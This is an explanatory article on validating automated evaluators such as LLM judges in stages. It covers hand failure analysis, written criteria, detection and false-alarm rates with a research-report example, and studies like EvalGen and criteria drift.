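# Validating automated evaluators in stages before letting them make decisions

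## What automated evaluators are and what it means to let them decide

An automated evaluator, or check for short, is a program that judges whether a piece of work, such as a chatbot's answer, a piece of software or a scientific paper, meets a standard. Its judgement is usually a short verdict such as pass or fail. Programmers have long used simple checks to test code. Today a typical new check is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with written instructions on what to look for. Such a model will return a verdict on almost anything, but you can't tell from a verdict how often the model is wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to find out. A cautious way to do this is in stages. People first read failed work by hand and write down what makes it fail. They then measure how well the check separates good work from bad, and only after that consider letting it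 decide anything on its own.

Most automated checks are code tests, trained classifiers or LLM judges. A code test is a program that runs the work being evaluated, or compares it with an expected result, and returns pass or fail according to a fixed rule. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI programmers, uses code tests. The AI receives a real bug report from a Python project, and its fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the tests that already worked still do. The AI company Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as the strengths of code tests. However, code tests are brittle because they can fail a correct answer that takes an unexpected form.

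A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from examples labelled by people. It assigns a text a category or a score, sometimes within milliseconds. The main difficulty is obtaining the examples. Eugene Yan's survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* notes that such classifiers require effort and high-quality labelled data.

An LLM judge is an automated evaluator made from a large language model and written instructions, and it needs no training examples. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) divides the judge's input into the output to rate, the instructions for rating it, and a set of permitted answers, such as yes and no. The model writes a reply, which the surrounding software maps to one of the permitted answers. The instructions can be as short as one prompt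 in Yan's survey, which consists of the question "Is the sentence supported by the article?" followed by the article and the sentence. They can also be much longer. A judge prompt for the company Honeycomb, reproduced in hamel.dev's practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, contains a description of the company's query language, guidelines for grading queries, and worked examples with an expert's critiques. Some judges pick the better of two outputs, but that format suits matters of taste more than matters of fact. Unlike most code tests, an LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same item in different runs.

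People use automated evaluators despite these defects because human grading is slow and costly. One common use is checking whether a new version of an AI product gives worse answers, since rereading hundreds of answers after every change takes too long. According to Anthropic, Descript, whose AI agent helps users edit video, began with manual grading and moved to LLM judges that apply the product team's criteria, with periodic comparison against human graders. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions with a "slightly lower signal" over a few that people grade well. That advice is sensible if the loss of signal is in fact slight, which someone has to measure.

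Automated evaluators are also used to screen research papers. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that an AI system reviewed each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and at a cost of under $1 per paper. Automated checks can also catch problems that people miss. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the chairs of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, note that such checks have found apparently invented references in papers that had already passed human review at other conferences. They conclude only that people and programs fail in different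 ways.

### A check on research reports

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 research reports a month. 10% are flawed, meaning that their data do not support the main conclusion, and the rest are sound. An LLM judge checks every report and flags the ones it classes as flawed. Before relying on it, the staff test it on 200 reports that experts have already classified, 100 as flawed and 100 as sound. It flags 80 of the flawed reports and 15 of the sound ones.

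| | Flawed reports | Sound reports |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags the report | 80 (caught) | 15 (false alarms) |
| Check passes the report | 20 (missed) | 85 (rightly passed) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The columns give the experts' verdict, which the staff treat as the truth, and the rows give the check's verdict. "Positive" here means flawed, just as a positive medical test means disease.

The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of flawed items that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the check flags, here 15 out of 100, or 15%. (Many papers instead give specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 85%.) Neither rate means much alone. A program that flags every report has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because its false-alarm rate is also 100%. A check can also have a low false-alarm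 rate but miss many flawed items. Yan's survey describes a test in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. It flagged fewer than 5% of the consistent summaries, but only 30 to 60% of the inconsistent ones.

The base rate is the share of items that are flawed in the population where the check is used. In the example it is 10%, or 100 of each month's 1,000 reports. The table does not show the base rate, because the staff made half of the validation reports flawed ones to have enough of them to count. Using the table's 50% as the base rate would overstate it fivefold.

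### Verdict and authority

Suppose the judge flags a report. The organisation could log the flag and do nothing else, show it to an editor who reads the report and decides, or send the report straight back to its author without anyone reading it first. The verdict and the chance that it is wrong are the same in all three cases. The difference is in the verdict's decision authority, meaning the power of a check's verdict to settle an outcome without a person judging the case.

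A false alarm in a log is a wrong line in a file. In front of an editor it costs some reading time, and perhaps tilts the editor's opinion. Once the organisation enforces flags, a sound report goes back, and its author may be the first person in a position to notice the mistake. Missed flaws change character as well. If editors still read every report, they have a chance of catching what the judge passed, and if a pass means publication they do not. To let a check decide is to turn its errors into outcomes. (There are finer grades of authority between these, each with its own demands on the evidence.)

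Guerdan and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of a judge's ratings. In content filtering, the ratings determine which of an AI system's outputs to suppress. In prevalence estimation, they are used only to estimate how common something is, such as toxic language. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a prevalence estimate, but in filtering, each error means an output is wrongly suppressed or wrongly let through. A judge may therefore be accurate enough to estimate prevalence but not to filter.

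Both conferences left decisions to people. The AAAI reviews were clearly labeled, contained no scores or recommendations, and replaced no human reviewer. The senior committee members who decided on papers could read them alongside the human reviews. Under the heading "assistance is not authority", the CHI chairs state that no AI system accepts or rejects a paper. They also concede that having a human in the loop is not enough. A conference has to decide what the tool produces, who sees it, what that person should do with it, and what happens when the person and the tool disagree. One of the tools that Cox and colleagues describe, an AI report meant to help chairs reject papers before full review, was not used in the actual review process.

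Giving a program full authority is common. The test suites in SWE-bench Verified decide whether each fix counts, without a person reading it. Usually this is fine, but a check can work as designed and still give the wrong answer. Anthropic describes a benchmark task about booking a flight in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed by the written criteria, although it had found the user a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen.

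### Trust from construction and trust from measurement

Some checks can be trusted without counting their errors. Lean, a proof assistant, is a good example. It is software in which a mathematician or an AI writes out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check all of it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. If the rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, no invalid proof can pass, however long it is and whoever wrote it. The detection rate for invalid proofs is therefore 100% by design and doesn't have to be estimated from a sample of bad proofs.

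In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to referee by reading. One day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that nanoda, one of the outside checkers, checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

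Running several proof checkers is useful even if the first has a design that cannot be fooled, because programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. One response was to encourage more independent checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from another. Another response was to prove the checkers correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities name two checkers with such proofs, con-ron and Breitner's con-leche, among those that accepted the Riemann proof. For each, there is a formal proof, which takes set theory as given, that it cannot accept a false proof.

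Even with a perfect kernel, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm because nobody will manage to prove the statement. A more harmful mistake is a formal statement that can be proved but differs from the advertised one. Xena looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code and found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean could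 easily have assumed so.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the evidence is unusually good. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory checked the version in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the new code proves exactly that statement.

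An LLM judge comes with no such guarantee. No set of rules implies that it will flag an unsupported conclusion, and "the data do not support the conclusion" has no formal definition that a kernel could check. Trust in the judge has to come from measuring its performance on examples. In the usual procedure, as Guerdan and colleagues describe it, several people rate each item in a validation set, an analyst combines their ratings into one label per item, and the judge's agreement with those labels becomes the measure of its quality. Because that measure comes from a sample, it is evidence about similar items judged by the same model under the same instructions, and much weaker evidence about anything else. The same is true of trained classifiers. Code tests are a mixed case because the program applies its rule exactly, but people have to learn from experience whether passing the tests means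 that the software works.

### The four stages

For a check that has to earn trust by measurement, the work divides into four stages, each of which answers a different question.

1. Failure analysis: what actually goes wrong? People read outputs by hand, note what is wrong with each, and group the notes into kinds of failure.
2. Criteria: what makes an item pass or fail? People turn the failures they saw into written rules, one for each point.
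3. Measured discrimination: how well does the check separate flawed items from sound ones? The staff run it on items with known labels and count, as in the table above.
4. Grant of authority: what may the verdict settle without a person? The answer depends on the measured error rates and on what each kind of error costs.

The first three stages follow common practice. In the hamel.dev guide, an expert marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique. The developers then build a judge from those critiques and revise it until it agrees with the expert acceptably often. The guide's author has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, but this is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, so it suggests that this order works without showing that it is better than others. The guide has no equivalent of the fourth stage and hardly needs one, because its judges help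 developers find faults in their own product, and a developer who doubts a verdict can look at the output. The organisation with 1,000 reports a month would need the fourth stage as soon as it wanted to send reports back without anyone reading them. It would also need to have done the first two stages properly, because a detection rate of 80% means little if the experts were unclear about what counts as an unsupported conclusion.

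## Reading failures by hand before building a check

Failure analysis, which practitioners usually call error analysis, is the first of the four stages. It produces a list of the ways the work goes wrong, with a count for each, so that people can decide which failures deserve a check. *AI Evals*, a collection of advice by the consultant Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, recommends doing this before writing a detailed rubric. Reviewers who start with a rubric can focus so much on its items that they overlook everything else, and their idea of good work shifts as they read anyway, a change researchers call criteria drift.

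The grouping method comes from grounded theory, an approach in qualitative research that derives categories from the data instead of fixing them in advance. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes the steps and applies them to the errors of AI models that read text from images. Researchers first give each raw observation a short descriptive label (open coding). They check new observations against the existing labels and refine the labels (constant comparison), then group related labels into broader categories (axial coding). They stop when new material no longer adds or changes a category, a point they call theoretical saturation.

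### The procedure on research reports

At the organisation that receives 1,000 research reports a month, staff begin with a varied sample of reports from different fields, based on different kinds of data. Since only 10% of reports are flawed, 30 reports drawn at random will contain about three flawed ones, and the staff would have to read about 300 to see 30. They therefore have good reason to add reports that look suspicious, for example because readers complained about them or a program flagged them. However, *AI Evals* points out that complaints miss the problems nobody reports, and that a program that looks for likely failures favours the kinds it can already find. It recommends keeping some random items in every batch.

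Someone who knows the field then reads each report, gives it a pass or a fail, and writes a critique explaining why. A few invented entries show what comes out:

| Verdict | Critique | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Says the app improves sleep, but good sleepers were more likely to keep using it | Cause claimed from a correlation |
| Fail | Draws a conclusion about all adults from 42 students | Conclusion wider than the sample |
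| Fail | The conclusion reports a 30% drop, the results table 13% | Conclusion contradicts the report's own figures |
| Pass | The sample is small, but the report says so and claims only a possible trend | None |

The third column comes later, when the staff group the critiques. At first they only record what is wrong, without trying to work out the cause.

The passing reports need critiques too, because good work also contains mistakes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that debate a question before answering it. A language model labelled the errors and found at least one in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended in the right answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. A wrong framing of the question persisted through the debate in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the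 successes. Someone who read only failed debates could easily have blamed reasoning errors for the failures.

The number of failure types depends on how finely people group the failures. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, 1,000 errors produced 415 initial labels, which a human expert then grouped. *ProbeAgent* (2026), an automated system for diagnosing AI agents, turned 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions. It is hard to build checks from a list that long, but coarse groups can hide differences that matter. *AI Evals* gives the example of a "login issues" category that combines crashes after login with slow logins, although the two need different fixes. If the staff picked suspicious reports, the counts show which failures recur in those reports, but they are little help in estimating how common the failures are among all reports.

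Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, applied grounded theory to research done by AI. They ran eight AI agents on 100 tasks based on published science, for a total of 800 runs. Experts read complete runs, noted whatever went wrong, and regrouped their notes until further reading gave nothing new. They ended up with a list of 45 failure patterns. Over five rounds, three experts then independently labelled the same 50 runs and sharpened the definitions.

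Many of the failures could not be seen in the final report alone. An agent might claim a result that its code did not produce, or describe a method that it never ran. The experts could detect these failures because they had the logs, code and data. The organisation's readers would need at least the data and code too. Otherwise they will pass such reports, and so will any check built on their verdicts.

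### Critique shadowing

The best-known practical version of failure analysis is the procedure Husain calls critique shadowing in the hamel.dev guide. One principal expert, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, decides what is acceptable. Relying on one person keeps the verdicts consistent. The expert starts with about 30 items and keeps reviewing until no new failures turn up. The developers then fix any obvious faults, and the expert looks again, before anyone builds an LLM judge. A judge is meant to find faults, so there is little sense in building one for a fault that is already known and can be fixed.

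The organisation can't repair other people's research, but it can change its submission form. If many reports fail because they omit the sample size, adding a required field for it will solve most of the problem.

The guide places sorting failures into kinds after building the judge. Husain and Shankar's more recent advice puts it first, which seems right, since nobody can write a criterion for each kind of failure before knowing the kinds. In *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) also recommend reviewing more items than before, at least 100, and reading at least the first 30 without AI suggestions.

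Husain firmly opposes asking the expert for a score from 1 to 5, because people don't know what to do about a 3 and different raters mean different things by it. When he has compared such scores with experts' judgements, the two have tended not to correlate. *AI Evals* adds that raters choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a difference takes a larger sample. Where partial credit matters, it suggests asking several yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of five expected facts is present.

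Like the rest of the guide, these reasons come from consulting experience, not from an experiment. That experience is considerable, and Husain and Shankar (2026) mention more than 50 companies as well as their students in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*. But clients who hire a consultant are not a random sample, and *AI Evals* warns that it offers "sharp opinions", not universal truths. The argument about sample size is doubtful as a general rule, because it holds only if the extra grades on a longer scale are mostly noise. If raters use a five-point scale consistently, reducing it to two grades throws away information, and detecting a difference will usually take more items, not fewer.

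The better argument for pass or fail over a scale is practical. The organisation will either send a report back or not, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. With pass or fail, the expert decides while looking at the report, whereas a scale leaves the decision to whoever later picks the cutoff, who may not have read any reports. The drawback of pass or fail is that a slightly overstated conclusion and an invented dataset both count as one fail, and only the critiques record the difference.

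### Benchmarking and red-teaming

A benchmark runs systems on a shared set of tasks with scoring fixed in advance. It is good for comparing systems, but its score covers only what the designers thought to test and usually doesn't show why a system failed. *AI Evals* mentions an agent that cancels customers' orders. A high score on graduate-level science questions is little evidence that the agent will cancel the right order. Failure analysis has no fixed list of tasks or faults, so it can turn up problems nobody expected, but it is poorly suited to ranking systems.

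Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, for example by submitting a report with cleverly faked data to see whether it gets through. If it does, the red team has shown that the failure is possible, but not that it ever happens in ordinary use. Failure analysis of ordinary reports will miss an attack that nobody has tried yet, so an organisation whose authors have a motive to cheat needs both methods.

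### Rare failures

Suppose that 30 reports drawn at random contain no case of invented data. If a share *p* of all reports has this fault, the chance that none of the 30 has it is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If 30 reports show no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 10%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. With 100 clean reports the bound is about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reports approximates the bound. A fault present in 1% of reports, or ten a month, has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30.

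This calculation requires a random sample. A sample chosen for variety may well be more likely to include odd failures, but it gives no such bound, so it makes sense to keep the random part separate. The staff can also search directly for a rare fault that would do serious harm, using signals that tend to go with it.

The same arithmetic applies to the rule of stopping when nothing new appears. If the last 30 random items showed no new kind of failure, up to 9.5% of items might still contain one. Even that figure is slightly optimistic if people kept reading until they got such a run. A sample of 100 random items has a 99% chance of including a kind of failure present in 5% of items, but only a 63% chance of including one present in 1%. So 100 items will probably reveal most of the common failures, but a team that stops there should expect to add to its list later.

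### Failures that one expert cannot see

More reading does not help if the reader can't recognise the failure. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 chatbot conversations alongside notes from the users and found failures in 45 of them. An answer could look plausible by itself but be useless to the person who asked, because it missed their goal or made claims they couldn't check. Similarly, a statistician may notice that a report generalises too far but not that its instrument cannot measure the quantity in question.

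A single principal expert gives consistent verdicts, but at the cost of that person's blind spots. One cheap test is to have someone with a different background read some of the same reports without seeing the first set of notes. If the second reader finds kinds of failure that the first never mentions, one reader is not enough. (Experts who see the same fault but disagree on whether it should fail a report are a separate problem.)

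### Failures that appear only on repeated runs

An AI system that writes reports may respond to the same request with a sound report today and a flawed one tomorrow. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a few runs can miss. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on two small language models, then ran every prompt another 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe answer in the first five runs, but 790 of these (16.0%) produced at least one in the next 150. For Gemma 3n E4B, 5,610 prompts produced no unsafe answer in the first five runs, and 214 of these (3.8%) did in the next 150.

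We would expect this from the formula for rare failures. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all five runs, and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen. Five runs were enough to estimate how often the model fails, but not to identify which prompts it fails on.

Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so the study also tested whether the first five runs could help find the hidden failures. A small model, trained on the prompts' wording and meaning and on the early results, ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. For Qwen, picking the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. A team with limited compute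 could start with the top-ranked prompts, although most of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%.

Some of these hidden failures may not be real. An LLM judge labelled the answers, and it agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 answers tested. Each prompt has 150 answers, and one false alarm among them is enough to make the prompt count as a hidden failure.

### Whether a language model can do the reading

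Reading failures by hand is slow, so people may want a language model to do it. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, using 297 failed outputs whose faults people had already described. The best models, which are now far out of date, gave a matching explanation in about two thirds of cases, even though they were given the correct answer and told that something was wrong.

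In a more recent study with better results, Pitre and colleagues had language models build most of their list of failures, while people set the broad headings and tidied up. They then asked human annotators to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the list, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its finer categories. This suggests that a model with some human guidance can cover most of the failures people notice.

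Language models still miss some known failures when checking new work. Fei and colleagues asked a model to find their 45 failure patterns from the record of each run, and it caught 63.5% of what the experts had found. An AI agent that could open all the files and followed a stricter procedure caught 80.7%, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the files from that of the procedure. Both also had a list of what to look for, and new kinds of failure are probably harder to find. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted 705 reported problems by hand partly because emerging failures are often missing from a model's training data.

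The labelling model's strength relative to the models being studied also matters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used AI to label thousands of chatbot transcripts, after each author had reviewed 100 by hand. The study attributes part of its success to labelling with models much more capable than the chatbots in the transcripts. A team studying the newest models has no such advantage. However, the study also found that a person can often review even one transcript thoroughly only with AI help, because there is so much to look up. Using a model to check facts for a human reader is much less risky than using it to replace the reader.

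If a model does all the reading, the people who must later write the criteria won't know the material. Researchers who took part in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) objected to automating open coding for this reason. Reading the model's notes first doesn't fully solve the problem, because early suggestions can bias the reader, as Husain and Shankar warn. In their procedure, a person annotates the first 30 items alone. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. This division of labour seems sensible, although 30 is a rule of thumb.

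Using the same model to read the failures and later to act as the judge creates another risk. Any fault the model can't detect will be missing from the list, and so from the criteria and perhaps from the examples people use to test the judge. The judge could then score well on a test that omits the failures it is worst at finding. Human readers miss faults too, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the judge.

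## Turning observed failures into written criteria

Once the staff have listed the ways reports go wrong, they can write a criterion for each failure worth checking. Experts use the criterion to label reports, and an automated check uses it to judge them. If the criterion is vague, the experts' labels contradict each other, and when the check disagrees with a label, nobody can tell whether the check or the criterion is at fault.

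### What a usable criterion contains

The question "Is the conclusion supported?", a natural first attempt at a criterion for the research reports, is hard to apply. Most reports draw several conclusions, and the question doesn't specify which one counts, how strong the support has to be, or whether graders may use outside knowledge. Suppose a small survey finds more lung disease among smokers and concludes that smoking damages the lungs. The wording allows one expert to fail the report because a survey like this can't show the cause, and another to pass it because the conclusion is true.

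A usable criterion covers one kind of failure, gives a rule for pass and fail, includes examples close to the border, and says what evidence the check may use. The staff's notes contained three kinds of unsupported conclusion, so the vague question becomes three criteria. The first might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Failure | The report claims a cause, but the study shows only a correlation |
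| Fail if | The main conclusion states or implies that one thing causes another, and the study's design cannot tell a cause from a correlation |
| Pass if | Anything else, even if the report has other faults |
| Borderline fail | "App users slept better, so doctors should recommend the app." There is no word for cause here, but the advice makes sense only if the app works |
| Borderline pass | "App users slept better. Only a randomised trial could show whether the app is the reason." |
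| Evidence | Take the main conclusion from the abstract. Use the report, its tables and its data, but not the authors' reputation or outside knowledge of whether the claim is true |

The borderline examples are probably the most useful part, because experts seldom disagree about the clear cases.

Anthropic suggests that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a task, and this test applies to criteria too. In *FinProBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim for a probability of at least 0.9 that two evaluators give the same score. They reject phrases like "the analysis is deep and thorough" and prefer criteria based on what an evaluator can observe, such as whether the components of a fund's excess return add up to the total within 0.3 percentage points.

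Agreement between experts isn't enough to make a criterion useful. They would agree almost perfectly on whether a report has a section on limitations, but flawed reports have such sections too. Asking a language model for criteria that discriminate well doesn't help much either. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model wrote criteria for 750 pairs of answers, this request barely changed how differently the criteria scored the two answers in a pair. Testing candidate criteria on six sample answers and keeping those that separated the answers best worked better, but almost 18% of the chosen criteria were not valid for the task. When the researchers removed invalid candidates first, about half of the gain remained. All of these effects were small, and even the best set of criteria picked the better answer only about half the time. It seems sensible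 both to test each criterion on real reports and to have someone who knows the field confirm that it still makes sense.

Criteria drawn only from observed failures can also miss standards that good professionals follow without stating them. For this reason, Wang and colleagues derived their criteria from 1,723 real financial documents. Criteria that a model wrote from the task description alone did nearly as well in conventional occupations but much worse in specialised ones. An organisation that receives reports from unfamiliar fields could read a few excellent reports from each field alongside the failures.

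### Code or a language model

*AI Evals* recommends code wherever a fixed rule can identify the failure, and an LLM judge where identifying it requires judgement. A simple code check may need only a few passing and failing examples for each condition, while the guide suggests 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure an LLM judge checks. *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) adds that LLM judges need weekly maintenance.

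For the research reports, code can check whether the sample size field is empty or whether the percentages in a table add up to 100, but it can't reliably decide whether "the app was linked to better sleep" implies a cause. Some criteria need both code and a language model. If the conclusion reports a 30% drop but the results table shows 13%, the model can find the two figures and code can compare them. The comparison is exact, so the remaining risk is that the model picks out the wrong number.

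### EvalGen and criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" and presented EvalGen, a tool to help developers write checks for language model output. The study used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so its accuracy figures are out of date, but its observations about people are less dated.

In EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests pass/fail criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While this runs, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades, and a report card shows how well the selected checks together agree with the grades.

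The measure of agreement, which the paper calls alignment, combines two rates. Coverage is the detection rate and the false failure rate is the false-alarm rate, where an output counts as flagged if at least one check flags it. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

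For the research-report check, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, this gives 2 × 0.80 × 0.85 / 1.65, or about 82%. A check that flags everything scores zero, but one that flags half of all outputs at random scores 50%, so a middling score is less impressive than it sounds. The formula also weights detection and avoiding false alarms equally, even when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

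The researchers first compared EvalGen with *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, fully automatic tool that derives checks from the edits a developer makes to a prompt. If someone adds "Don't reference race in your answer", they have probably seen an answer that did. SPADE turns such edits into candidate checks, often more than 50, and then selects a small set that catches the known bad outputs without too many false alarms.

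The comparison used two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 extracted information from 84 doctor-patient conversations and had to leave out personal details. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task but worked from criteria the researchers had written.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
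|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE's nine caught 24, with the same false-alarm rate. One of SPADE's checks searched for fixed phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used an LLM to judge whether the description stayed positive throughout. On the medical task, the two tools did equally well, but EvalGen needed fewer checks.

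Members of the team that had graded the outputs wrote EvalGen's criteria, so they had a good idea of what was wrong with the outputs. The result fits the advice to read failures before writing criteria, but it is weak evidence that a newcomer using EvalGen would do as well. Neither tool produced a check reliable enough to make decisions. EvalGen's product checks flagged 39% of the good descriptions, and the medical checks missed two thirds of the bad outputs.

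The researchers then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The standard task was to check the output of a prompt that extracts well-known people and other entities from tweets. Only two participants graded outputs before choosing criteria. While grading, five of the nine changed their minds about what they wanted. They thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

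Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. One participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another admitted to giving some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The sessions also showed that two people can agree on the words of a criterion and mean different things. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags. One participant meant that "#Nike" in a tweet should not count as an entity, while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second participant. Further grading couldn't help the first, because all the candidate checks were based on the wrong interpretation. Including a borderline example in the criterion might have helped.

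Nine people and one short task are not much evidence, and the study didn't count how many verdicts the drift changed. But the finding has some independent support. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners trying out a different tool. Participants said they needed several rounds to refine their criteria, and one struggled because he had to define them before seeing any outputs. Several evaluation tools still require users to state their criteria at the start, according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026).

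### Freezing the criteria before measurement

Criteria drift makes it unclear what a validation measures. Suppose an expert labels 200 reports and decides at the 120th that advice to use a product counts as a causal claim. The first 119 labels follow one rule and the rest follow another, so a detection rate calculated from all 200 doesn't describe how the check performs under either rule. If criteria depend on the outputs people have seen, settling the criteria before reading any outputs won't prevent this.

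Grading more outputs may not settle the criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep testing what the law means, and ask whether validating an evaluator can ever be finished.

A workable reply is to separate development from measurement. During development, the staff change the criteria whenever the reports they read give them reason to. They then freeze the wording and examples, relabel any earlier reports they still want to use, and test the check on reports that were not used to write the criteria or tune the check. *AI Evals* likewise reserves some of the labelled examples for one final test. The resulting claim is narrower but has a definite meaning, for example that the check catches 80% of the reports that are flawed under version 4 of the criteria.

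The experts who label the final set will also see new cases, some of which will make them want to change the rule again. They should still apply the frozen rule and record their objections for the next version, which will need fresh reports for its own test. The EvalGen participant did this by grading consistently. This is right during measurement, but it can leave the staff with a check that matches a rule the experts no longer fully believe in, so it makes sense to count the objections. If there are many, the staff froze the criteria too early.

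People's standards can also change while the written criteria stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models. The analysis includes only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters rated both answers bad in 17.1% of the votes on these models. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters over time. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

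These voters had no written criteria. A precise rule should leave less room for such a shift, but a word like "implies" still leaves some. A partial remedy is to include the same reference items in every round of grading. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a similar correction that uses control ideas to anchor ratings from two different periods. The organisation could mix the same 20 old reports into each batch without telling the experts. If the experts fail more of these reports than they did last year, their standard has become stricter.

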